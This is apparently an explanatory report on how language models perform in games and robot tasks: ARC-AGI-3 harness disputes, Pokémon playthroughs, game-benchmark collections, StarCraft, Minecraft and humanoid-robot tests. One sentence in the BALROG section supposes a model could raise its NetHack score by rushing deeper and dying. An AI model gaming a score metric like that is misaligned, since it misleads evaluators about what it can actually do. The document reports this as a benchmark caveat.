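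But a program of the game isn't essential. NVIDIA adapted AVO, its agent for improving the low-level code that runs on its chips, and chose not to centre it on such a program. AVO plays directly from the board, given as text. It keeps a lasting memory of earlier results, and a separate supervisor redirects it when it gets stuck or repeats itself. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves and scored 100%. The same model needed almost exactly as many moves in Tycho, the system by Lehmann and colleagues, which can build a program of the game for planning.

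NVIDIA's headline result is that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but NVIDIA also warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% score comes from the semi-private games and the 100% score from the public ones, and the two runs used different reasoning settings.

Memory and code don't guarantee a good score either. In May, the Foundation adapted the OpenClaw agent to the games and gave it both. ARC Prize lists the agent's score on the public games as 5.2%.

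### Why a perfect score on the public games proves little

Anyone can study the public games, so a high score may partly reflect what the developers learned from them. The Foundation demonstrated the extreme case with a harness, described in *ARC-AGI-3*, that requires no intelligence from the model and scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves made by people.

Help can also come from another model. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, Bedi (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games, then gave them to an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model. The second agent scored 96.4%. By comparison, ARC Prize lists the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% on the hidden games. Bedi openly presents the result as learning from manuals, but a reader who saw only the score would not know that the agent had read any.

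Most harness developers avoid sharing information between games and start each game with a clean memory. They can still inflate a score by choosing among runs, whereas a person gets only one first attempt at a game. Schema's 99% comes from playing every game with Claude Opus 4.8, using the stronger Fable 5 to replay those that scored below 80%, and keeping the better score. PRO-LONG's highest figure, 97.4% with Fable 5, takes the better of two runs on each game. A system with an even chance of scoring 100% or 0% on a game averages 50% on a single run, but 75% when only the better of two runs counts.

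An early test by the Foundation showed that a harness can help a lot on one game and not at all on another. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

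The Foundation concluded that the models could perceive the boards well enough, and that success with an engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. Because tr87 wasn't among the three games the researchers had worked with, the 97.1% shows that a harness can work on a game its designers hadn't seen. But the test also shows that success on one new game was a poor guide to success on the next.

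It is unclear whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's scores fit the paper's description better. If the newer policy is right, a perfect public score can't be dismissed on the grounds that the games were too easy, though developers could still prepare for them.

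### The dispute over fair conditions

When the Foundation launched the test, it said its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning nothing beyond the minimal interface. It wanted a model to start as a person would, walking into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. If engineers build a strategy into the software, the score partly measures the engineers' intelligence. The Foundation also argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding".

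This is a good argument against a harness built for ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning, which contains no information about the games. Chollet accepted the distinction after OpenAI published its experiment. As The Decoder reports, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but said general settings available to all users were fair. The Foundation, which now reports both kinds of result, still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

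OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way people use it and the way its developers trained it. The comparison with people strengthens this argument, because no human tester forgot their plan after each key press. The Foundation aims to give people and models the same procedure, and formally it does, but only the models lose their plans under it.

The analogy with amnesia is imperfect, though. In the Standard harness, a model gets an exact record of recent boards and moves, which human testers had to remember without a scratch pad. It can also leave itself notes of any length. Someone who forgot their thoughts but had that record and a notebook could play quite well, as Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests. Deciding what to note for later is a real skill that long projects often depend on.

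Much of the disagreement is about whether the software that manages a model's memory is part of the system being tested. A person's memory is part of the person, but a model's weights don't change during a game, so software has to keep whatever the model learns there as text or some other stored state. Even the Standard harness does some of this. To judge whether unfamiliar games are harder for AI than for people, it seems reasonable to include memory features that come with the model and work the same way for every task, which makes the Provider Adapter the better test.

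The adapter is a worse test for comparing companies because it gives each model different software. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but considers it acceptable if the Foundation reports the settings and costs clearly. The adapter does remove a possible disadvantage for Sol. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the official harness had used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already offered, which would have put Sol at a disadvantage. Small differences between adapter scores mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

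Researchers also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which hides some of what they want to study. They can read the notes in the Standard harness, but a model with a low Standard score may have misunderstood the game, or understood it and not written enough down.

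## Can models finish long video games made for people?

The ARC Prize Foundation gave its human testers at most half an hour on an ARC-AGI-3 game, whereas Pokémon FireRed takes a person about 25 hours. To finish it, a model has to remember what it is doing over many thousands of moves, which the best models can now do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots alone in June 2026, and in July OpenAI reported the same of GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, models had needed maps and helper programs to finish the simpler original. But the models had read a great deal about Pokémon, and Fable 5 did much worse on a version it could have read almost nothing about.

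### What the game involves

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical games from the 1990s, and FireRed is a remake of Red. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches creatures and trains them in battles. To finish, the player has to win badges from eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road, and beat five strong opponents in a row.

The screen shows only a small part of Kanto at a time, and some buildings have many floors, so players can easily get lost. They also have to remember places they need to return to. For example, a small tree blocks the way to one gym, and the player can cut it down only with a move obtained in another city. Battles take planning because creatures lose health and can use each move only a limited number of times before they need to rest. Battles also involve chance, which ARC-AGI-3 does not.

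However, Pokémon is forgiving. A player who loses a battle loses some money and goes back to the last place where the team rested, but keeps everything else. Models can keep retrying for a very long time, so they can make progress despite a lot of bad play.

### From three badges to the Hall of Fame

In early 2025, Anthropic began a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played *Pokémon Red*. The model needed roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, according to the developer Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). On the stream, it had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions.

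Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to finish one of these games. Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, started streaming it playing Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model finished on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang kept changing the harness during that run, so it was partly a development project. Gemini then finished the game a second time in half as many hours.

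The table lists the main runs, with figures from the developers and people who followed the streams. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Date | Model and game | Actions or steps | Elapsed time | Help beyond screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red (unfinished) | over 200,000 | — | Data from game memory, navigation tool |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | about 106,500 | 813 hours | Data from game memory, text map, helper agents, changes during the run |
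| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | 36,801 | 406 hours | Much the same, but fixed in advance |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | 6,470 | over 7 days | Map, lists of goals and items |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | 24,178 | 17 days | Data from game memory, tools the model wrote |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | 9,454 | 108 hours | Map |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | — | — | Marked walkable tiles, zoom, stored screenshots |
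| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | — | — | None, according to Anthropic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | — | — | None, according to OpenAI |

GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about a third as many steps as OpenAI's earlier model o3, which took 18,184. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* notes that GPT-5 trained one creature until it could beat everything and neglected the rest, a tactic popular with young children. Gemini 3 Pro's run was more sophisticated. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that it finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game than Red, without losing a battle.

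Anthropic's models took a year longer than Gemini to finish Pokémon, and the post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes where they got stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 steps to reach an office tower called Silph Co., about 50,000 more to get through it, and 112,000 for a mansion later in the game. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, versus roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but then got stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

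Models have since finished other kinds of games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model took a day to finish a three-dimensional puzzle game that people usually finish in a few hours.

### Hours, steps and the game's own clock

If Red and Blue take a person about as long as FireRed, Gemini took more than 30 times as long as a person on its first run and about 16 times as long on its second. GPT-5 took at least seven times as long. The models played day and night, so Gemini's 813-hour first run lasted less than five weeks.

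Step counts are harder to compare because a step can be one button press or a long series of them. Opus 4.7 could enter more presses per step than earlier Claude models, and a commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspects Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. So GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Gemini's 36,801 actions don't show that GPT-5 played nearly six times as efficiently.

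The game's own clock can mislead even more. When Hu had Fable 5 play the start of FireRed, it took 6 hours and 45 minutes, but the clock advanced by only about 19 minutes. Hu estimates that a person would need two and a half to three hours for the same part. The 19 minutes may be wrong, because Hu says the game never paused while the model was thinking.

The best comparison with people comes from Pokémon Emerald, where people and models played the same opening section up to the first gym. The game kept running while the models were thinking. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, report these times:

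| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry, trained for this route | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that used a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

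For the winning entry, a language model divided the route into small goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. These networks could act much faster than a language model, but they were specialized. They also used more steps than some slower entries. The winner took 1,608 steps, while the fifth-fastest entry took 649, the fewest of any.

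By late 2025, an entry built on a language model could play the start of Pokémon Emerald almost as fast as an average person. Models still took longer than people to finish full games that year, from about three times as long for GPT-5.1 on Crystal to more than 30 times for Gemini's first run on Blue. One reason may be that a single obstacle could stall a model for days.

### How much the harness did

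In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang describes the harness for the first Gemini runs. The harness read the player's position, the state of the team and details of the map from the game's memory. It drew a grid over each screenshot and gave Gemini a text map that filled in as the model explored. Gemini could also call other copies of itself, one to plan routes and one to solve the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. In the second run, another copy reviewed its play every 25 turns.

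Zhang doesn't consider the map cheating, because people build a map in their heads as they play and models could not yet do so. Allowing the map seems fair if the goal is to learn what a model can do with good tools, but Gemini's first completion is then little evidence of whether the model could navigate without one.

Zhang also intervened during the first run. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions limits on the use of escape items. Zhang says the model received only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

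Comparing Claude's and Gemini's progress in Pokémon in spring 2025 is unfair because Claude's harness gave it less help. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reported that Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000 when Gemini was far ahead. It also noted that neither model read the screen well, and that Gemini got more detailed labels and a text map to compensate.

Without any harness, the models in the Emerald competition made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also lost track of how far they had got, even when they ran models that had succeeded in the organisers' harness.

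Newer models need much less help. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's models on Emerald with screenshots, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of the 31 tracked milestones in 24-hour runs. The text map may have helped a lot, since models often struggled to read their surroundings from pixels.

The same researchers also let the models improve their own harness during play. At regular intervals, the model checked its recent moves for problems, then rewrote its instructions, notes and helper programs. With these changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% of the milestones at about 40% lower cost, but the small model Flash-Lite fell from 20% to between 3% and 13%. A model apparently has to be fairly capable to write tools that help it.

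A harness can also do so much that the player hardly needs to understand the game. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) reports that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week. Jev only picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it whenever it reached a dead end.

The FireRed runs of 2026 had the least help of any full playthrough in the table. Anthropic says Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included the number of steps or the time taken in its announcement, and Anthropic didn't publish its harness.

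Developers use the label "vision-only" loosely, so it needs checking. Hu examined nine well-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Several others, including some whose developers said the model saw only the screen, gave the model coordinates from the game's memory.

Hu therefore built a harness to check Anthropic's claim. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarised the recent history, and the harness deleted the rest. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, which supports Anthropic's claim for the early game. However, Hu stopped after 2,000 turns, long before the mazes and boulder puzzles that had trapped earlier models.

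### Mistakes that kept coming back

Misreading the screen was the most obvious problem. To get through Silph Co., the player needs a key card lying on the floor. Opus 4.5 usually overlooked it or mistook it for a person, and searched the building for weeks. In Victory Road, the player must push boulders onto floor switches, and neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could reliably find the switches. Opus 4.7 recognised them even without the zoom tool its developer had just added.

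Better vision may not be the whole explanation. A commenter who watched the stream says Opus 4.6 detected that the switch looked different from the rest of the floor but classed it as decoration. A person who needed somewhere to push a boulder would probably try the one odd-looking tile first. Opus 4.7 still had similar trouble. In one puzzle, it had located a switch to the left but took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

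Models also got caught in loops. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat old actions once its history grew well past 100,000 tokens. A longer record of the game could therefore make the model play worse, which is one reason harnesses condense the history. Gemini 3 Pro still lost hours in Crystal because it assumed, without testing this, that a radio dial used the left and right buttons rather than up and down.

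Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that an approach was failing, but it sometimes gave up too soon. For instance, it left a dark tunnel to get a move that lights up caves, even though it didn't need the light because its harness already marked the walkable tiles.

False notes could do more damage than a bad move, because the model reread them every turn. In an early test by Hu, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns, regardless of what the screen showed. Hu then added a rule to the prompt that notes are guesses and need testing. In the mansion, Opus 4.5 also kept recording the wrong effects for switches that open and close barriers.

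Models could also delete useful notes. Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 kept useful notes on the boulder puzzles and could quickly solve them again when it had to.

Planning has improved less clearly. Gemini 3 Pro often noted that it should change the order of its team but didn't do so until it was already in a battle. It also tended to work on one goal at a time, even when it could have combined two. Opus 4.7 lost a close match against the final opponent, then bought healing items before it tried again. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues found that model families had different weaknesses. Some kept switching goals, while others stuck to a bad plan or spent too long deliberating. In battles, weaker models sometimes followed one small error with a series of worse ones and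 lost games they could still have won.

It is hard to say how much of Claude's improvement came from the model alone. Its developer added the zoom tool and a way to store screenshots for Opus 4.7, but had earlier removed some help, including a second Claude that reviewed the first one's play. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newer harness, since a full game takes so long. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away an item that would have let it leave Victory Road in the middle of a puzzle. Earlier models had lost a lot of progress when they left mid-puzzle.

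### Had the models read the walkthrough?

Fans have written guides to Kanto for decades, and language models have been trained on them. Hu found clear signs of this in Fable 5's reasoning. On turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, the model wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop in Viridian City and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. Fable 5 also predicted which creature its rival would choose. It recalled these plot details even though Hu's prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

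The same model did badly on Pokémon Crystal in Hu's harness. In a session of 763 turns, which included restarts from the beginning, it never reached the end of one of the first roads. Its knowledge of Crystal included roughly where to go, but was much vaguer than its knowledge of FireRed. Hu concludes that the model played fluently where it remembered the game in detail. But this is one short test, and the road may be harder than the first road in FireRed.

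Walkthroughs can't fully explain the later Claude models' progress, because the earlier models were trained on them too. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, the models had memorized the plot and the rough location of important items, but little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get past the third badge. Later models must have been better at something else, such as seeing the screen, keeping notes or abandoning a failed idea.

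Companies might also have trained their models on Pokémon specifically, since the streams were good publicity. Neither Hu nor the post on Opus 4.7 gives evidence that Anthropic did.

### Altered and newly released games

Hu's next experiment tested the walkthrough objection more directly. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu gave Fable 5 the Chinese translation of the fan-made game Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, released in January 2026. The player joins the criminal gang that is the enemy in the official games. Hu used the same harness as for FireRed and again stopped after 2,000 turns.

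| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in estimated human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Elapsed time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Tokens the model wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times it wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |

By these estimates, Fable 5 took about two and a half times as long as a person in FireRed, but about ten times as long in the unfamiliar game.

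The model could still learn. It lost to a fellow recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It also worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. Its main trouble was finding its way. On turn 456, it stood in front of a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, where teams rest, and walked on. On turn 1,570, it received a task that involved the Pokémon Center on that island. Nearly 400 turns later, it was still guessing where the building was.

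Hu thinks the model's weak point is turning what it sees into a map. This fits the 2025 runs, in which developers helped their models a lot by giving them a map. In FireRed, memorised knowledge of Kanto may have partly served the same purpose.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Hu acknowledges. There was only one run of each game, and the human playing times are estimates. The fan-made game also starts in a confusing warehouse, whereas FireRed starts in a small, simple town. Measuring progress in human playing time accounts for some of this difference, but only if the estimates are accurate. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Fable 5, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people did, so it might do better than Fable 5 here.

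Models have done better in other altered or new games. In August 2025, Gemini finished the hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow. But Yellow Legacy is still set in Kanto, so Gemini's knowledge of the region was still useful. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is good evidence that a model can cope with a new game, although GPT-5.6 Sol could have read about the first Slay the Spire. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

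Slay the Spire tests planning over many battles, but it doesn't test whether a model can find its way, because a map shows the possible routes. Finding its way gave Fable 5 the most trouble in Team Rocket Edition. Hu has proposed a cleaner test, in which a model plays the official FireRed with the geography secretly rearranged. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but the model's memory of where things are would mislead it.

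## In which games and interactive tasks do people still do better?

Researchers have also tested models on games other than Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3, both in large collections and individually, sometimes alongside human players. In early 2026, the best models got less than a tenth of the typical person's score across 100 casual games. Newer models have since beaten untrained people at some long strategy games. By December, the models' clearest remaining weaknesses were in fast games that don't pause and in handling objects with a robot's hands, although few tests of either kind include a human score.

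### Collections of games with human players

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a general intelligence should be able to learn any game that people design for one another, with no more practice than a person gets. They sampled about 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam, and selected 100 popular ones that can be played in a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played these versions and told the model what to fix.

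The 106 human participants each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times, also with two minutes of game time, but the software paused the game after every second so that the model could choose its key presses for the next second.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which total failures lower sharply, and the researchers counted any result below 1% of the human median as 1%. A model that matched the typical person in 65 games and made no progress in the other 35 would score only 20%. The tested models, however, trailed people in almost every game. They made hardly any progress in 30–40% of the games and got only 10–30% of the human score in most of the others. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how things behave.

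These results are now mainly of historical interest. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Models improved a lot on ARC-AGI-3 later in the year, so newer ones would probably do much better on AI GameStore too, though not necessarily as well as people.

*BALROG* (2024), an older collection of six game environments, includes NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time and ends for good when the character dies. In November 2024, models did reasonably well in the easier environments but came nowhere near winning NetHack. As Epoch AI explains, the NetHack score depends on how deep into the dungeon the character gets and what experience level it reaches, so a model might raise its score by hurrying down to a place where it will soon die. Reasoning models had barely appeared then, so the result is a poor guide to how well models can play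 NetHack now.

Tests from the second half of 2026 gave more mixed results. *FM-Bench* (2026) uses a management game that lasts 20 simulated years. Players make bids without knowing what the other side will accept, and a high wage bill can leave them one bad season away from dismissal. Of six people who had never played it before, four failed before the end, and the other two scored 74.6 and 60.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 16 points more than the better of those two, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about the same as that person.

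Epoch AI also tests models on the board game Earthborne Rangers. A model normally plays ten times in a row, can take notes, and is graded on the better of its last two scores. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI has found average scores above the median human's. Taking the better of two scores helps the models a little, but they also have to carry what they have learned from one game to the next.

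In November, *Game2Player* (2026) compared models with 15 first-time human players on a collection of tasks called PlayerBench. Both had the same instructions, and the people played in real time. The strongest commercial models got about 60% of the way through the tasks on average, which is not the same as 60% of human performance. People also made less progress on the tasks that the designers rated as harder.

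A model's progress score can also be much higher than its completion rate. A small model that the researchers trained on recorded gameplay reached 31.2% progress but completed only 15.0% of the tasks.

### Slow thinking and fast games

A model may do badly in a fast game because it chooses bad moves, or because it chooses good ones too late. Faster hardware could fix only the second problem. Pausing the game while the model thinks helps show which problem it has.

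GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, but slowly. According to K.K. (2026), in *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略*, it took under two hours of game time but 23 hours and 38 minutes of real time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that it made 3,336 tool calls. On average, each call therefore took about 25 seconds of real time and advanced the game by about two seconds. Astra would have needed to be about twelve times as fast to play at roughly normal speed.

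The models in AI GameStore did badly even though their games paused for them once per second. Games that demand quick reactions might have needed more frequent pauses, so Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models scored about as badly in these as in the whole collection, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap between models and people. Many models also took at least 20 minutes over a game that people played in two.

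StarCraft: Brood War is a strategy game from the 1990s in which both sides build bases and armies and fight in real time, so the game continues while a player decides what to do. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had AI coding agents play 171 matches and judged that none got beyond beginner level. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still reasoning.

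Swerdlow suspects that some newer models also lost games because they spent too long reasoning. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, which each played 18 matches at each of three reasoning settings.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Actions per minute | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Low | 25.7 | 14 |
| Astra | Medium | 17.2 | 16 |
| Astra | Extra high | 12.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 18.1 | 12 |
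| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 10.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 8.0 | 11 |

Sol did slightly worse at its highest setting than at medium, but a difference of two matches could easily be chance. Astra won every match at the setting where it acted least often, about once every five seconds. Against other models, better decisions apparently helped Astra more than quicker ones. A good human player would put much more pressure on a slow opponent, and these matches didn't test how well Astra would play under that pressure.

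### Trouble with pictures

*BALROG* tested visual perception by having models play the same games from text alone and with pictures. The models did worse with the pictures. *BALROG* attributes this to severe problems in how models that accept images make decisions. o3's results on ConceptARC and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games fit the same pattern.

Models have since become better at reading a screen, as Claude's progress in Pokémon showed. But RoboColiseum, a robot control test from October 2026, suggests they still depend heavily on clear images. All four models lost points when the testers added noise to the camera images or blocked part of the view, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. GPT-6.1 Sol lost more than twice as many points as any of the others.

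The experiment shows that the models perform worse when the images are bad. A person steering a robot using a blurred camera feed would presumably do worse too, so comparing the models with people would require human operators who see the same images.

### Long games and late feedback

A game's length alone no longer stops the best models. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. To reach it, players must make tools, build a portal to another dimension, collect rare items there and find an underground stronghold. The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world, divided up the work themselves and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

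Unlike a person at a keyboard, the agents didn't have to aim with a mouse. They wrote 2,783 programs that used Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots, to move their characters. They died 605 times in total, or about once every 11 minutes per agent. They reached the dragon's dimension halfway through the run, then needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

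Minecraft characters return after dying, and the agents could recover one another's belongings, so persistence made up for many mistakes. Persistence can't do that in games where death is final, such as Slay the Spire, and models still lose most of the time at that game's hardest setting. But they are improving fast there too. Chen notes that only months earlier, the best models could barely beat the game at all.

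In long games, the effects of a decision can also take a long time to appear. In the management game, several of the human players left money unused early and ran into trouble seasons later. The same kind of delay also caused problems for models, but the best of them handled it better than these six people did.

The people, though, worked out general rules for themselves, abandoned failing policies, and built an outside aid to track things the game didn't display. *FM-Bench* identifies these as the abilities the models lack. If that is right, a model can beat an untrained person overall and still be worse at correcting its own strategy. Six players are too few to be sure.

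A model may do badly in a long game because it does not know a good strategy, or because it knows one and fails to carry it out. Epoch AI tried to separate these causes when it launched its Earthborne Rangers test, at a time when models learned little from playing repeatedly. It gave the models detailed information about the game and all the advice an experienced player could think of, which it compared to handing over the answer key. Epoch AI reported that the models then completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, so a lack of strategic knowledge was only part of the problem. The later models that passed the median human must have improved at more than remembering advice.

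A similar experiment on games with hidden rules had a different result. *DiG-bench* contains 70 of these games and, unlike ARC-AGI-3, doesn't penalise players for experimenting as long as they stay within a generous limit on moves. Telling models the rules helped them much more than it should have if they had mainly struggled with planning or remembering a long history. This is consistent with rule discovery being a main source of difficulty.

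For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt. As with ARC-AGI-3, this doesn't show how the average person would do. Some players used pen and paper, and one reported trying to solve the puzzles during dinner. Results varied widely between models, and the weakest, the small open model Qwen 3.6, beat only one game.

### Strong opponents

In a game against others, a good plan can fail because the opponent has a better one. StarCraft also requires players to act quickly, so a slow model's defeats don't show how good its strategy is.

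*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) removes the need for models to react quickly by having them write a program in advance to play StarCraft. Each model has an hour to write its program and can test it in practice games. The program then plays the match alone and can react as fast as any other program. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs of any model, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

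This gap may come from a lack of time before the match, because the human programmers didn't have to finish in an hour, but it can't come from thinking too slowly during the match. McPheeters acknowledges that the time limit matters, but adds that real tournaments for these programs are significantly harder than this test. Practice also seems to matter. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents, although better models may simply have practised more.

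None of this isolates the effect of an opponent who adapts. A cleaner experiment would have a model play a rival whose strategy is fixed, then play the same rival when it is free to adapt. If the model did much worse against the adapting rival, adaptation would be the likely reason. People would need to play both versions too, since they also find an adapting opponent harder to beat.

### Handling objects with a robot's hands

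Physical tasks test seeing and moving, Moravec's original examples. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models controlled it through coding agents. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, after which it kept only the notes and programs it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

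The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results for six of the tasks show how uneven the models' abilities were.

| Task | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Reach a goal without moving a package | Every model succeeded in every episode |
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | Astra succeeded in every episode |
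| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | Astra succeeded in every episode |
| Conveyor | Fit a part onto a cart | Astra succeeded in every episode |
| Dishwasher | Put a dish in the rack | All models together managed 5 in 90 episodes |
| Laundry | Put all the laundry in the washing machine | No model got a single item in |

The piano, abacus and conveyor account for 30 of Astra's 61 successes. In the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes, or 44%. The conveyor result shows that Astra could do some precise assembly, despite its failures with dishes and laundry.

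A score of 100 on the test means full success in every episode, not human-level performance. Most adults can load a washing machine, but they do it with a sense of touch and hands they have used all their lives. A fairer comparison would give people the same simulated robot, the same camera and five practice attempts, and some of them might also fail.

People and AI can be compared directly on a simpler robot. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Fetch, teams of people tried to operate a robot dog. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on all the tasks that the participants had completed. These included working out how to connect to the robot, which is largely a computing problem. Claude still had trouble using the robot to move a beach ball precisely.

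In July 2026, Anthropic compared several ways of connecting models to robots. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot. The models could therefore often decide what the robot should do but not produce the movements.

Some failures have more to do with not knowing how to hold an object. In one RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The robot and its controls were the same, so the instruction must have supplied something the model had not worked out from the image.

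Memory also mattered. With a record of its earlier actions, the system put a block into a box in all four test layouts. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts is a very small sample, but the repetition resembles the loops that models fell into in Pokémon.

In the October test, all four language models did worse than Paimon, a specialised robot-control model, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. They did better than specialised models at following instructions and understanding space. A month later, Playground, which evaluates robot software for developers, ranked two language models above every dedicated robot-control system in its index (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). The index combines different benchmarks, so the two rankings aren't directly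 comparable.

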